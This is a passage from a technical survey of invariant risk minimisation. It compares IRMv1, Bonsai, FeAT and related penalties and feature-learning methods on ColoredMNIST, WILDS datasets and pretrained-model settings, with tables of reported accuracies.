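Chen and colleagues show in Proposition 4.3 that once both features have settled under ERM, the next IRMv1 step strengthens shape and weakens colour. For example, in the two-bit model at a = 1.10 and b = 1.73, the IRMv1 derivative is −0.058 in the environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and +0.058 where it agrees 80% of the time. The average loss is at its minimum at this point in the model, so its gradient is zero and the first step follows the penalty alone, raising a and lowering b by about twice as much. The proposition covers only this one step, but it explains why IRMv1 can work after ERM pretraining even though it learns neither feature from a random start.

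For the ColoredMNIST flip rates, Chen and colleagues conclude in Corollary 4.4 that if ERM has learned colour but almost no shape, the next IRMv1 step weakens the shape feature further. The penalty would then remove shape, the feature it is supposed to favour.

The corollary does not specify the exact colour weight, and in the two-bit model the result depends on it. Suppose a = 0 and b = 1.0, so that ERM has learned colour only partly. The outputs are too small in both environments, and the penalty is positive because scaling them up would lower the loss. Adding a little shape makes the predictor more accurate, so the best outputs are even larger and the penalty increases. Once λ is above about 8, this increase outweighs the reduction in loss, and training lowers the shape weight.

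At b = 1.73, where ERM settles, the same calculation gives the opposite result. The outputs are now too large in one environment, and adding shape reduces the penalty, so the first step raises a. The direction of this step changes at about b = 1.56. In this model, the damage occurs only when pretraining stops before the network has fully learned colour. The result is still a good reason to learn the shape feature before applying a heavy penalty, because nothing in the model suggests that IRMv1 reliably discovers it.

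### The Bonsai algorithm

To obtain features that ERM would learn slowly or not at all, Zhang and colleagues make the easy features useless and train again. They call the method Rich Feature Construction, or Bonsai, after the art of keeping trees small by constant trimming. It works as follows:

1. Pool the training environments and train a network f₁ with ERM, stopping when accuracy on held-out examples shows overfitting.
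2. Split the training examples into those that f₁ classifies correctly, A₁, and those that it gets wrong, B₁.
3. Train a new network f₂ from random weights. At each step, compute the average loss on each group and follow the gradient of the larger one. Stop at overfitting, as before.
4. Split the examples again according to f₂, add the two new groups to the collection, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
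5. Train one final network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones. It has a shared representation and a separate linear classifier, or *head*, for each earlier network.

Training on the group with the highest loss is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst loss over several datasets. Zhang and colleagues call the training rounds *discovery* and the last step *synthesis*. Bonsai ignores which environment an example came from, so only the later penalised training needs that information.

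On ColoredMNIST, f₁ classifies by colour, so colour always agrees with the label in A₁ and never does in B₁. A classifier that relies on colour therefore does well on A₁ but badly on B₁, and its worst-group loss is high. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups. A network can lower both losses together only by learning shape, so f₂ learns shape.

The synthesis step uses *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of others. The network has a separate head for each f_k, trained with the predictions of that f_k as target labels. On examples that every earlier network classified correctly, all the heads have the same target, so these examples don't help separate the features. The training loss averages over these examples and the remaining ones separately, so that the easy ones don't dominate.

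Zhang and colleagues use linear heads because they want the final network to have nearly the same architecture as the earlier ones, and copying only the last layer is the smallest change that gives several outputs. With powerful heads, the network could also reach a perfect distillation loss without learning a useful representation, if the representation passed the image through unchanged and the heads did all the computation.

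### Why a lower worst-group loss means a new feature

The discovery rounds rest on a short argument about minimum and maximum losses. Let C_i(Φ, w) be the average loss on group i of a linear classifier w on top of features Φ. Take the features found so far, Φ_old, and look for the mixture of groups on which they perform worst, even with the best classifier for that mixture:

R_old = max over mixtures p of [min over w of Σ_i p_i·C_i(Φ_old, w)].

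Here the p_i are non-negative and sum to 1. The losses are convex in w and the mixture enters linearly, so von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to change places:

R_old = min over w of [max over i of C_i(Φ_old, w)].

This is the lowest worst-group loss that the old features allow. Now let the features change as well:

R_new = min over Φ and w of [max over i of C_i(Φ, w)].

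Suppose R_new is lower than R_old, and let p* be the mixture that was hardest for the old features. The new network's loss on p* is an average over groups, so it cannot exceed the loss on the worst group, R_new. No linear classifier on the old features gets a loss below R_old on p*, so the new network must contain something useful that the old features lacked.

In the two-bit model with squared loss, suppose the old features contain only colour. The hardest mixture weights the groups A₁ and B₁ equally, because colour then carries no information about the label. R_old is therefore 0.5, the loss of a predictor that always outputs zero. Adding shape lowers the worst-group loss to 0.375.

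A third round finds no new features. If f₂ follows shape, the collection now also contains a group where shape is always right and one where it is always wrong. With weights of 19% on the group where shape is right, 40% on the one where it is wrong, and 41% on the one where colour is wrong, both labels are equally common for every combination of shape and colour. No predictor based on the two bits can then achieve an error below 0.5, and a network could do better only by memorising images.

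The argument is exact for the losses it compares, but it does not establish whether the new feature is invariant. Memorising examples also lowers the training loss on the worst group, so the algorithm depends on the held-out examples to stop training in time. "New" means only that a linear classifier could not have obtained the same result from the old features, so a non-linear combination of them would count as new.

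Swapping the maximum and minimum also saves work. Without the swap, each round would involve finding the hardest mixture for the old features, training new features on it, and merging the old and new features before the next round. Training directly on the worst group avoids this search and requires only one merge, at the end.

### ColoredMNIST from four starting points

Zhang and colleagues then compared six penalties from four starting points: random weights, ERM pretraining, a Bonsai representation that training could continue to change, and a *frozen* Bonsai representation, which they held fixed while training only the last layer. They used two discovery rounds of 50 and 500 epochs and a synthesis step of 500 epochs. These are the test accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

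| Method | Random weights | ERM | Bonsai | Bonsai, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | 49.8% | 65.5% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| IGA | 51.8% | 50.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Fishr | 53.9% | 69.2% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| CLOvE | 43.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| ERM (no penalty) | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |
| Oracle | 72.1% | – | – | – |

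IGA benefits most. It stayed near chance after ERM pretraining of any length but reached 70.0% on frozen Bonsai features, so its penalty could evidently select shape when the features included it. Frozen Bonsai features add a point or less for IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr, which already did well with the right amount of pretraining.

The greater benefit is that the six methods score more consistently. They differ by almost 19 points after ERM pretraining but by only 2 points on frozen Bonsai features. The penalties have very different formulas, so most of the variation after ERM pretraining probably came from the features and the optimisation, not from what each penalty measures. All the scores come from settings tuned on the test set. The search over pretraining lengths gave the ERM results an extra advantage, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose Bonsai's epochs by accuracy on held-out data that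 resembled the training data.

### Why freezing helps, and why ERM still fails

Four of the six methods do better when the Bonsai representation is frozen than when it can change, and IRMv1 gains more than three points. Zhang and colleagues connect this with the drift they had seen from a perfect starting point. If a penalty cannot keep the right features in place, freezing them partly makes up for that failure.

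Freezing the earlier layers also prevents memorisation, which was one of the main ways a penalty could fall to zero while the network still used colour. Only 391 of the network's about 306,000 weights are in the last layer, far too few to memorise the flipped labels of 50,000 images. The last layer can only change how much it relies on existing features, which makes the problem much more like the two-bit model, where the classifier uses very little colour when λ is large.

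The unfrozen runs may also look better than they would after longer training, because short runs leave little time for drift. For the unfrozen runs, Zhang and colleagues searched stopping times of at most 48 epochs for IRMv1 and V-REx and 24 for the other four methods, compared with 480 or more after ERM pretraining. On frozen features, they let IRMv1 run for up to 3,000 epochs, which would make sense if the long, narrow ravine in its penalty is still there and progress along it is slow.

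Freezing does not help if the features are poor. Chen and colleagues compared frozen and unfrozen ERM features on ColoredMNIST, and freezing lowered the accuracy of IRMv1 from 67.3% to 59.8% and that of V-REx from 68.6% to 66.0%. The unfrozen runs had two advantages: their pretraining length was chosen by a search, and they could keep improving the shape feature. With frozen Bonsai features, both methods reached 70.3%. The frozen ERM and frozen Bonsai runs differ only in their features, so comparing them gives the most direct evidence that ERM had not learned shape well enough on this dataset, despite what the linear theory suggests.

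ERM reaches only 35.6% on frozen Bonsai features, well below chance. The features encode both shape and colour, and nothing in the ERM objective favours shape, the invariant one. In the two-bit model, when both are available from the start, ERM gives colour a weight of 1.73 and shape a weight of 1.10, and the resulting classifier is right 10% of the time at test. Chen and colleagues got 11.2% when they trained the last layer with ERM on their own frozen Bonsai features. The 35.6% figure is probably higher partly because the stopping time was chosen by test accuracy.

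On ColoredMNIST, rich features therefore make it easy for a model to use either shape or colour, but it needs the environments and the invariance penalty to learn to prefer shape. Spectral decoupling is the exception. It does not compare environments, so its 70.4% result depends on stopping training before the drift described earlier.

### When shape predicts better than colour

One could object that Bonsai succeeds on ColoredMNIST because its second round happens to find the right feature. Several simpler methods rely on this. They assume that a network learns the shortcut first, then train a second model on the examples that contradict it. LfF, one of the nine methods in the pretraining experiment, works this way.

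Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2021) propose another method in *Predict then Interpolate* (PI). They train a classifier on one environment and apply it to another, where its mistakes help identify which correlations are unstable. They prove that mixing the correctly and wrongly classified examples in the right proportions removes the unstable correlation. Since those proportions are unknown, they minimise the loss on the worst group instead.

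On ColoredMNIST, PI reaches a test accuracy of 70.9%, slightly higher than every penalty applied to frozen Bonsai features. The first classifier relies on colour, and the split separates examples by whether colour agrees with the label. Worst-group training then produces a classifier that relies on shape.

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption with InverseColoredMNIST, which changes the noise levels so that shape predicts the label better than colour in training. This should make the task easier, because ERM can now reduce training error more by using shape, the invariant feature. ERM reached 71.7% on frozen Bonsai features, but PI fell to 51.0%. PI's first classifier now relies mainly on shape, so the split makes shape useless and the second stage learns to predict the label from colour.

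The penalties on frozen Bonsai features did not have this problem. V-REx reached 84.0%, Fishr 82.6%, spectral decoupling 81.9%, IRMv1 80.3% and IGA 78.5%. Bonsai keeps the features from both rounds, so it doesn't matter which round shape was learned in. CLOvE is a partial exception. It reached 71.9%, which is no better than ERM, so the experiment shows only that Bonsai did it no harm.

Qiu and colleagues give a further reason to doubt methods that aim for the second-easiest feature. They studied hierarchical features, where learning the simple parts makes the harder parts easier to learn. The learning curves for these features resembled those on real datasets more closely than the curves for simple products did. Networks learned the shortcut and the true feature at the same time, so there was no early stage at which they had learned only the shortcut. Methods that depend on such a stage can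 therefore fail completely.

The same overlap could weaken Bonsai, since it also splits examples by whether a model predicts them correctly. If f₁ uses a blend of both features, its mistakes no longer separate examples by colour alone, and the second round may find a less useful feature. Bonsai keeps the features from every round, so it can't choose the wrong round, but it will still lack any feature that no round found.

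### FeAT: adding features to one network

Bonsai trains each network from scratch and merges them only at the end, so there is no way to check during training whether the shared representation has improved. The distillation step may also lose features. Chen and colleagues designed Feature Augmented Training (FeAT) to avoid both problems by keeping one representation throughout and adding to it in each round.

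At the end of a round, FeAT splits the training data by whether the current model is right. The examples it gets wrong form an *augmentation set*, which should contain features the network has not yet learned. The examples it gets right form a *retention set*, which represents what the network already knows. The next round starts with a new random classifier w_k on top of the existing representation Φ, and minimises

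(largest loss of w_k on any augmentation set) + κ × (sum over earlier rounds i of the loss of w_i on the retention set from round i).

The full training set counts as the first augmentation set, so the first round is ordinary ERM. In later rounds, the first term makes the network learn features that work where the earlier ones failed. The second term keeps the old classifiers working on the examples they got right, so that the representation doesn't lose the features they use. The retention weight κ is separate from the penalty weight λ, and Chen and colleagues found that a fixed value of 0.01 was enough. At the end, the method averages the classifiers from all the rounds.

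Storing every earlier set and classifier would take a lot of memory in a large network, so Chen and colleagues used a lighter version, iFeAT, in all their experiments. It keeps only the sets and classifier from the latest round.

They tested the features on the original ColoredMNIST and on a reversed version, in which shape agrees with the label 90% of the time and colour 80% or 75%. They froze each representation and trained only the last layer. The first column under each dataset gives the results for features from ERM:

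| Last-layer method | Original: ERM | Original: Bonsai | Original: FeAT | Reversed: ERM | Reversed: Bonsai | Reversed: FeAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% | 76.1% |
| IRMv1 | 59.8% | 70.3% | 70.6% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| V-REx | 66.0% | 70.3% | 70.8% | 81.2% | 82.6% | 84.7% |
| IRMX | 64.1% | 70.5% | 70.8% | 76.0% | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| CLOvE | 65.8% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 74.7% | 72.7% | 75.1% |
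| IGA | 62.4% | 70.2% | 67.1% | 73.7% | 74.7% | 83.5% |
| Fishr | 67.7% | 68.8% | 70.6% | 82.2% | 84.2% | 84.3% |

The oracle scores 72.0% on the original data and 86.6% on the reversed version. On the original data, FeAT and Bonsai are nearly equal for most methods, though Bonsai is three points better for IGA. Both are within about two points of the oracle in most rows, so neither has much room to beat the other. FeAT has a clearer advantage on the reversed version, almost six points with IRMv1 and nearly nine with IGA.

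FeAT also needs less training. On the reversed version it took 450 epochs, while Bonsai took 1,050 including synthesis. But FeAT ran for three rounds there and Bonsai ran for two, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from the method's design and how much from the extra round.

### Knowing when to stop adding features

The number of rounds matters because a round with nothing useful to learn can destroy what the network already has. To detect this, Chen and colleagues add the accuracy on the training set to the accuracy on the retention set. If the sum falls below 130%, FeAT discards the latest round and stops. This needs no test data. They report what happened after each round:

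| Dataset | Round | Training accuracy | Retention accuracy | Sum | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 85.1% | – | – | 11.1% |
| | 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 160.0% | 70.6% |
| | 3 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 128.8% | 10.1% |
| Reversed | 1 | 88.6% | – | – | 73.5% |
| | 2 | 74.3% | 85.9% | 160.2% | 17.3% |
| | 3 | 86.1% | 48.1% | 134.1% | 85.4% |
| | 4 | 77.3% | 29.1% | 106.4% | 12.5% |

On the original data, a third round cut test accuracy from 70.6% to 10.1%. A likely reason, based on the two-bit model, is that no feature remains to be found after one round finds colour and another finds shape. The network can then only relearn one of those features or memorise the training data. Its training accuracy was 84.9%, and this and the 10.1% test accuracy are almost exactly what a classifier that relies on colour would get.

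The reversed version shows the same alternation in the opposite order. Test accuracy is high after the first and third rounds and low after the second and fourth, as if each round learned the feature that the previous one had missed. The lighter version of FeAT may encourage this because it keeps only the latest split. A retention weight of 0.01 is also a weak constraint, and retention accuracy fell below 50% in the third round of both versions.

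The stopping test gives the right answer on both datasets, but only narrowly. The third round has a sum of 128.8% on the original data, where it has to be discarded, and 134.1% on the reversed version, where Chen and colleagues keep it. A threshold of 135% would have stopped FeAT on the reversed version after the second round, when test accuracy was 17.3%, and a threshold of 128% would have kept the third round on the original data. Chen and colleagues explain their threshold of 130% as a compromise between 80% training accuracy and 50% retention accuracy, which is reasonable for two datasets with known noise levels. The right threshold is much less clear on data where nobody knows how accurate a good classifier can be.

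## Whether rich features help on real data

ColoredMNIST has two useful features, and its designers chose which one would fail at test time. Real images contain an unknown number of useful features, and nobody can tell beforehand which are invariant. Zhang and colleagues tested Bonsai on Camelyon17, a collection of small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, where the task is to decide whether the centre of each image contains a tumour. The hospitals may use different imaging equipment and procedures, so similar tissue can look different between hospitals.

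Camelyon17 is part of WILDS, a set of benchmarks for real changes in data. WILDS fixes the role of each hospital: three supply 302,436 training images, a fourth supplies 34,904 for validation, and a fifth supplies 85,054 for testing. Experimenters can choose their settings by accuracy either on 33,560 held-out images from the training hospitals or on the fourth hospital's images. Neither option uses the test hospital's images, whereas in the ColoredMNIST experiments the settings were chosen by test accuracy.

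Zhang and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, with ERM and with three penalties: IRMv1, V-REx and CLOvE. These are the average test accuracies over five runs, in per cent. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs, and the penalty columns give the range of the three methods' averages:

| Starting point | ERM, tuned on training hospitals | Penalties, tuned on training hospitals | ERM, tuned on fourth hospital | Penalties, tuned on fourth hospital |
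|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (no Bonsai) | 66.6 ± 9.8 | 68.6–71.7 | 70.2 ± 8.7 | 68.5–69.1 |
| ERM, frozen | – | 69.6 | – | 69.2–70.7 |
| Two-round Bonsai | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 71.6–74.0 | 74.7 ± 4.3 | 75.3–76.6 |
| Two-round Bonsai, frozen | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 77.8–78.0 | 78.6 ± 2.6 | 78.6–79.5 |
| Three-round Bonsai, frozen | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 72.7–72.8 | 73.3 ± 5.3 | 73.2–75.5 |

Without Bonsai, results vary so much across random seeds that the differences between ERM and the penalties mean little. Frozen two-round features raise ERM's average by 8 to 12 points and cut the spread to under 3 points. On those features, the best penalty beats ERM by less than one point, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the features.

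On ColoredMNIST, by contrast, ERM still failed on frozen Bonsai features, because colour is the stronger cue in training and its correlation with the label reverses at test. There is no evidence that any visual cue for tumours reverses in the fifth hospital. If some cues only become less reliable there, a last layer that spreads its weight over many features loses little accuracy.

The 8-point gain is also less certain than it looks in the table. With five runs and a standard deviation of 8.7, ERM's 70.2% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain is only about twice its own standard error.

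The improvement came from combining features from different discovery rounds. The networks from the first three rounds scored 66.6%, 73.2% and 61.8% by themselves, while a last layer on the combined features of the first two reached 78%. Adding the third round made the combination worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weaker features in that round and to the difficulty of distilling more features into a representation of the same size. They mention that concatenating the feature vectors would avoid that difficulty but give a larger network.

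The distillation is also sensitive to weight decay. With a weight decay of 0.01 during synthesis, the new network reproduced 93.9% of the earlier networks' predictions on the training images, compared with 99.7% at the much lower setting used for the main results. ERM on the frozen features scored 75.2% at the higher setting, down from 78.2%, and the spread between runs tripled to 7.8 points.

Bonsai trains for longer than the ERM baseline, with 10 epochs in each of two discovery rounds and 20 in synthesis, compared with 10 in all for ERM. It also merges two networks into one, which could by itself make the results more stable. Zhang and colleagues did not distil two ordinary ERM networks in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from finding features that ERM misses.

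### The same methods on six datasets

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Camelyon17 and five more WILDS datasets, with FeAT as a third source of features. Camelyon17 is scored by average accuracy, as is RxRx1, where the model predicts which genetic treatment a cell has received. In CivilComments, the model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the score is the lowest accuracy for any demographic group. In FMoW, it predicts what a satellite image shows, and the score is the lowest accuracy for any region. In Amazon, it predicts how many stars a reviewer gave, and the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. In iWildCam, it predicts which animal a camera trap has photographed, and the score is macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally.

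| Dataset | ERM features, no penalty | Bonsai, no penalty | FeAT, no penalty | ERM features, IRMv1 | Bonsai, IRMv1 | FeAT, IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 77.8 | 75.7 | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 55.5 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 68.8 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| FMoW | 33.6 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 33.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| iWildCam | 28.2 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 27.6 | 29.7 |
| Amazon | 51.1 | 48.6 | 52.9 | 52.0 | 47.1 | 52.9 |
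| RxRx1 | 30.2 | 24.2 | 30.7 | 30.1 | 23.4 | 30.0 |

Bonsai no longer has an advantage on Camelyon17. Without a penalty, it clearly helps only on CivilComments, and it loses 2 to 3 points on Amazon and 6 on RxRx1. FeAT does better, but outside CivilComments its effect without a penalty ranges from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.5. Its best result on Camelyon17 is 80.4%, with GroupDRO, compared with 76.1% for GroupDRO on ERM features.

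On CivilComments, IRMv1 raises the score by 13 points with ERM features but by only 2 with FeAT features, so the penalty and the richer features seem to fix largely the same problem. This setting is easier than testing on data from a new hospital, because the demographic groups used to compute the score also appear in training. On FMoW, iWildCam, Amazon and RxRx1, none of the four methods that Chen and colleagues tried in place of ERM (GroupDRO, IRMv1, V-REx and IRMX) raises the score by more than 1.3 points with ERM features.

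### Why the two Camelyon17 results differ

Both groups used a DenseNet-121 and batches of 32 images, but much else differed. The accuracies here are for training without a penalty, with settings chosen on the fourth hospital:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5 | 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Length of each discovery round | 10 epochs, about 94,500 steps | 5,000 steps |
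| Penalty weights for IRMv1 and V-REx | 0.5 to 1,000 | 0.01 to 100 |
| ERM | 70.2 ± 8.7 | 74.3 ± 6.0 |
| Bonsai | 74.7 ± 4.3 (frozen: 78.6 ± 2.6) | 74.0 ± 5.3 |

The length of training is probably the most important difference. Chen and colleagues gave ERM, Bonsai and FeAT the same total number of steps, except that Bonsai also had its synthesis round. But Bonsai starts a new network in each round, so each of its discovery networks got half as many steps as the ERM network on Camelyon17, where there were two discovery rounds, and a third as many on Amazon and CivilComments, where there were three. FeAT keeps training the same representation, so splitting the steps harms it much less.

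It is not quite clear how short the rounds were, because Chen and colleagues list both 10,000 steps and about 10 epochs for Camelyon17, and at a batch size of 32, 10,000 steps is roughly one epoch. Either way, their discovery rounds were at most half as long as the original ones, and the learning rate was ten times lower.

In the synthesis stage, Zhang and colleagues trained for 20 epochs to imitate the discovery networks closely, whereas Chen and colleagues found that extra synthesis steps caused overfitting and made the results worse. This could be because the discovery networks had trained too briefly to learn much worth imitating exactly.

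Freezing the features may also matter. Except with IRMX, the Bonsai scores in the re-test are between 72.8% and 76.4%. Zhang and colleagues got similar scores, 74.7–76.6%, when later training could still change the features, and their large gain appeared only when the features were frozen.

Part of the gap also comes from the baseline. The re-test's ERM score was 74.3%, from twice as many runs, and the original frozen Bonsai result would beat that score by 4 points instead of 8. So the original experiment may have overstated the benefit, while the re-test probably understated what Bonsai can do with enough training.

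Bonsai's weaker results elsewhere may be partly due to its memory use. It needs several batches in memory at once, so Chen and colleagues had to cut its batch size from 16 to 8 on iWildCam and from 72 to 56 on RxRx1. It is also slower to train. On Camelyon17, ERM took 56 minutes, FeAT 101 and Bonsai 215. Someone with a fixed amount of compute could use the time saved by choosing ERM for more runs or a wider search, and the re-test is a reasonable guide to what Bonsai offers under that constraint.

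FeAT had a small advantage of its own on WILDS, because its retention weight was tuned for each dataset and ERM has no such setting. Chen and colleagues searched six values and chose ones ranging from 0.01 to 10. On ColoredMNIST, a fixed weight had been enough.

### Whether ERM features already suffice

These experiments bear on a dispute about what is wrong with ERM networks. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) argued that ERM may already learn features good enough for new environments. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2023) reached a similar conclusion. Its method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the last layer of an ERM network, on data without the shortcut. If these papers are right, the problem is mostly in the last layer, and ERM networks don't need the richer features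 that Bonsai and FeAT are designed to learn.

In reply, Zhang and colleagues pointed to their Camelyon17 results with frozen ERM features. A new last layer trained on those features reached only about 70% accuracy, whichever penalty they used, while the same procedure on frozen Bonsai features reached 78% or more. They concluded that the ERM representation was not rich enough.

Chen and colleagues ran the other side's test on all three kinds of features. The first column of figures is ordinary ERM, and the others are for a refitted last layer:

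| Dataset | Ordinary ERM | ERM features, refitted | Bonsai features, refitted | FeAT features, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 74.3 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| CivilComments | 55.5 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
| FMoW | 33.6 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| iWildCam | 28.2 | 23.2 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| Amazon | 51.1 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 49.3 |

On Camelyon17, refitting the last layer on ERM features gains 21 points, and richer features add almost nothing more. On CivilComments and FMoW, refitting again matters far more than the choice of features. The iWildCam and Amazon results are harder to use because refitting lowered the scores below those of ordinary ERM. The standard regression failed to converge on these two datasets, and Chen and colleagues had to write a replacement, so the scores probably understate what the features contain.

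The 95% on Camelyon17 depends on information that a real user would lack. WILDS has no validation set in which the differences between hospitals stop mattering, so the regression used a random sample of the pooled training and test images, including labelled images from the fifth hospital. Chen and colleagues call this protocol, which Rosenfeld and colleagues had used earlier, "cheating". The result shows that ERM features can separate tumours from healthy tissue in the fifth hospital once labels show how to combine them, but not that the same combination would work in a sixth hospital or that one could have found it from the three training hospitals.

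That difference in data is enough to reconcile the two sides, because features can contain information that a last layer won't use when its only labels come from the training environments. Kirichenko and colleagues ask whether the information is present in the features, while Zhang and colleagues ask whether the last layer will use it under that restriction.

Suppose a representation encodes colour at full scale and shape at a tenth of that scale. It still contains all the information about shape, since the last layer could multiply that feature by ten. But gradient descent builds up the model's reliance on shape 100 times more slowly than it would at full scale, because both the gradient and the effect of each weight change on the output are ten times smaller. The weight decay penalty for the same reliance is also 100 times as large. If colour does not predict the label in the data used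 to train the last layer, a regression run to convergence with little weight decay will still find shape. On the ordinary training data, colour explains most of the labels long before the model relies much on shape. A feature-building round that makes colour useless for prediction brings shape up to full scale, and the last layer can then learn to use it even in a short run with weight decay.

The ColoredMNIST results fit this account, since IRMv1 scored about ten points higher on frozen Bonsai features than on frozen ERM features. Whether an ERM representation suffices thus depends on how strongly it carries the invariant feature and on what labels are available afterwards. A hospital that can label a few hundred of its own images may do better to refit the last layer than to build richer features. (How many labels that takes is a separate matter, since the Camelyon17 regression had tens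 of thousands of images to draw on.)

Richer features can also carry more of the shortcut. Chen and colleagues fitted a last layer to predict the environment instead of the label, to measure how much the features reveal about it. A lower score is better. On CivilComments, the score fell from 82.2% with ERM features to 79.6% with FeAT features. On FMoW, it rose from 56.2% to 57.7%, and Bonsai features scored higher still. The last layer then has more to reject, though this is not a flaw in a method that aims to collect every predictor.

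### Large pretrained models as a starting point

Large pretrained models provide rich features without any discovery rounds. CLIP, for example, learned to match widely varied pictures with their captions, so its features should describe objects, colours and backgrounds. Researchers can freeze these features and train only a last layer. This leaves open whether an invariance penalty still helps.

Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, tested this on ColoredMNIST and on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. In training, the background usually matches the bird. The score for Waterbirds is accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Their own method, GRIT, uses pairs of images that differ only in the shortcut, such as the same digit in both colours or the same bird on both backgrounds. It finds the directions in feature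 space along which the pairs differ most, removes them, and then trains the last layer as usual. These are average accuracies over ten runs:

| Training of the last layer | ColoredMNIST | ColoredMNIST with GRIT | Waterbirds | Waterbirds with GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0% | 67.9% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| IRMv1 | 59.9% | 70.3% | 47.8% | 78.8% |
| V-REx | 54.8% | 68.2% | 48.3% | 81.0% |
| Fishr | 65.3% | 68.9% | 47.2% | 80.8% |
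| GroupDRO | 30.9% | 68.0% | 79.8% | 81.9% |

ERM on CLIP features gets 17.0% on ColoredMNIST, almost the same as the 17.1% Arjovsky and colleagues got with a small network trained from scratch. Pretraining supplies features for both shape and colour, but ERM still relies more on colour. The penalties correct much of this, with gains of 38 to 48 points. On Waterbirds, the same penalties do about 5 points worse than ERM.

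The GRIT columns help to explain the Waterbirds result. Once GRIT has removed the background directions, the penalties are 9 to 11 points better than ERM instead of 5 points worse. The penalties can evidently improve results with these features, but they did not isolate the background on their own. GroupDRO, which was given the group of every training image in this experiment, reached 79.8% without any pairs. Both large gains came from information about the shortcut, and someone has to know what the shortcut is to supply either the pairs or the groups. The pairs also need to cover every shortcut. On UrbanCars, where the background and a nearby object are both shortcuts, GRIT reached 56.7% in the worst group with pairs that varied only the background and 71.9% when the same number of pairs covered both.

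Feng, Liao and Lin (2026), in *Rank2Replace*, got a more favourable result for IRM. They used a pretrained network that divides each image into seven regions and describes each region by a vector. They froze these features and trained a small network on top, with environment labels that a vision-language model had assigned. The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs:

| Dataset | No penalty | IRM |
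|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 37.1% | 60.5% |
| CelebA | 51.7% | 55.9% |
| MetaShift | 43.5% | 56.7% |
| NICO++, autumn and rock | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| NICO++, dim and grass | 59.8% | 58.2% |
| NICO++, outdoor and water | 53.2% | 51.9% |

The 23-point gain on Waterbirds contradicts the loss on CLIP features, though it starts from a much lower baseline and varied by 9 points between runs. The pattern across datasets is more informative. On the first three, the model is scored on combinations of class and environment, so it mainly has to stop relying on a link between the two. On NICO++, the model is scored on target environments, such as photographs taken in autumn or among rocks, which is closer to the case of a new hospital. IRM lost 1 to 2 points on every NICO++ split.

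The gains also depend on accurate environment labels. With correct labels, IRM's worst-group accuracy averaged 61.3% over the four datasets, compared with 47.8% for training without a penalty. When Feng and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong, the average fell to 54.3%. With 30% wrong, it fell to 46.2%, so the penalty no longer helped. With labels from the vision-language model, the average was 57.6%.

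In these experiments, the IRM penalty still helped when the inputs were better. Feng and colleagues also trained with an augmentation that keeps the image region most relevant to the task and replaces the other regions with regions from another image. This raised worst-group accuracy to 65.3% without a penalty, and adding IRM raised it to 72.7%. The 7-point gain is not much smaller than the 10 points that IRM added on the original features.

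The evidence is thinner for language models. The CivilComments and Amazon networks in the WILDS re-test start from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and the penalties helped a lot on one of these datasets and hardly at all on the other. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) used a larger model, Llama-2-7B, in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*. They rewrote each reasoning problem for mathematics, medicine, law and science without changing its logical structure, and treated the four subjects as environments. On four reasoning benchmarks with a shift between training and test data, IRM averaged 66.7% and V-REx 67.3%, compared with 63.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

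That gain of 3 to 4 points is doubtful, because another experiment in the same paper suggests that the baseline was too weak. Cheng and colleagues' own method suppresses the parts of the gradient on which the four subjects disagree. To test it, they switched the suppression off and averaged the gradients over the four subjects, which is ordinary training on the same data. This scored 75.1%, 70.4% and 78.4% on the three benchmarks where they tried it. The fine-tuning baseline had scored 65.1%, 61.2% and 70.3%, close to what they got from training on a single subject. Plain averaging also beat both penalties by 5 to 6 points on all three benchmarks, so the paper gives no good reason to think that either penalty improves on a well-trained model without one.

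## Changing the optimiser instead of the starting point

Bonsai and FeAT give penalised training better features to start from. Other remedies instead change how training balances the penalty against the loss. They adjust the penalty weight λ during training, change the constraint, or change how the optimiser computes its steps.

### Loss and penalty as two objectives

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen et al.) treats the average loss and the penalty as separate objectives. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no other model improves on one objective without doing worse on the other. These models form the Pareto front, which is the lower-left edge of the set of possible models when loss is plotted against penalty.

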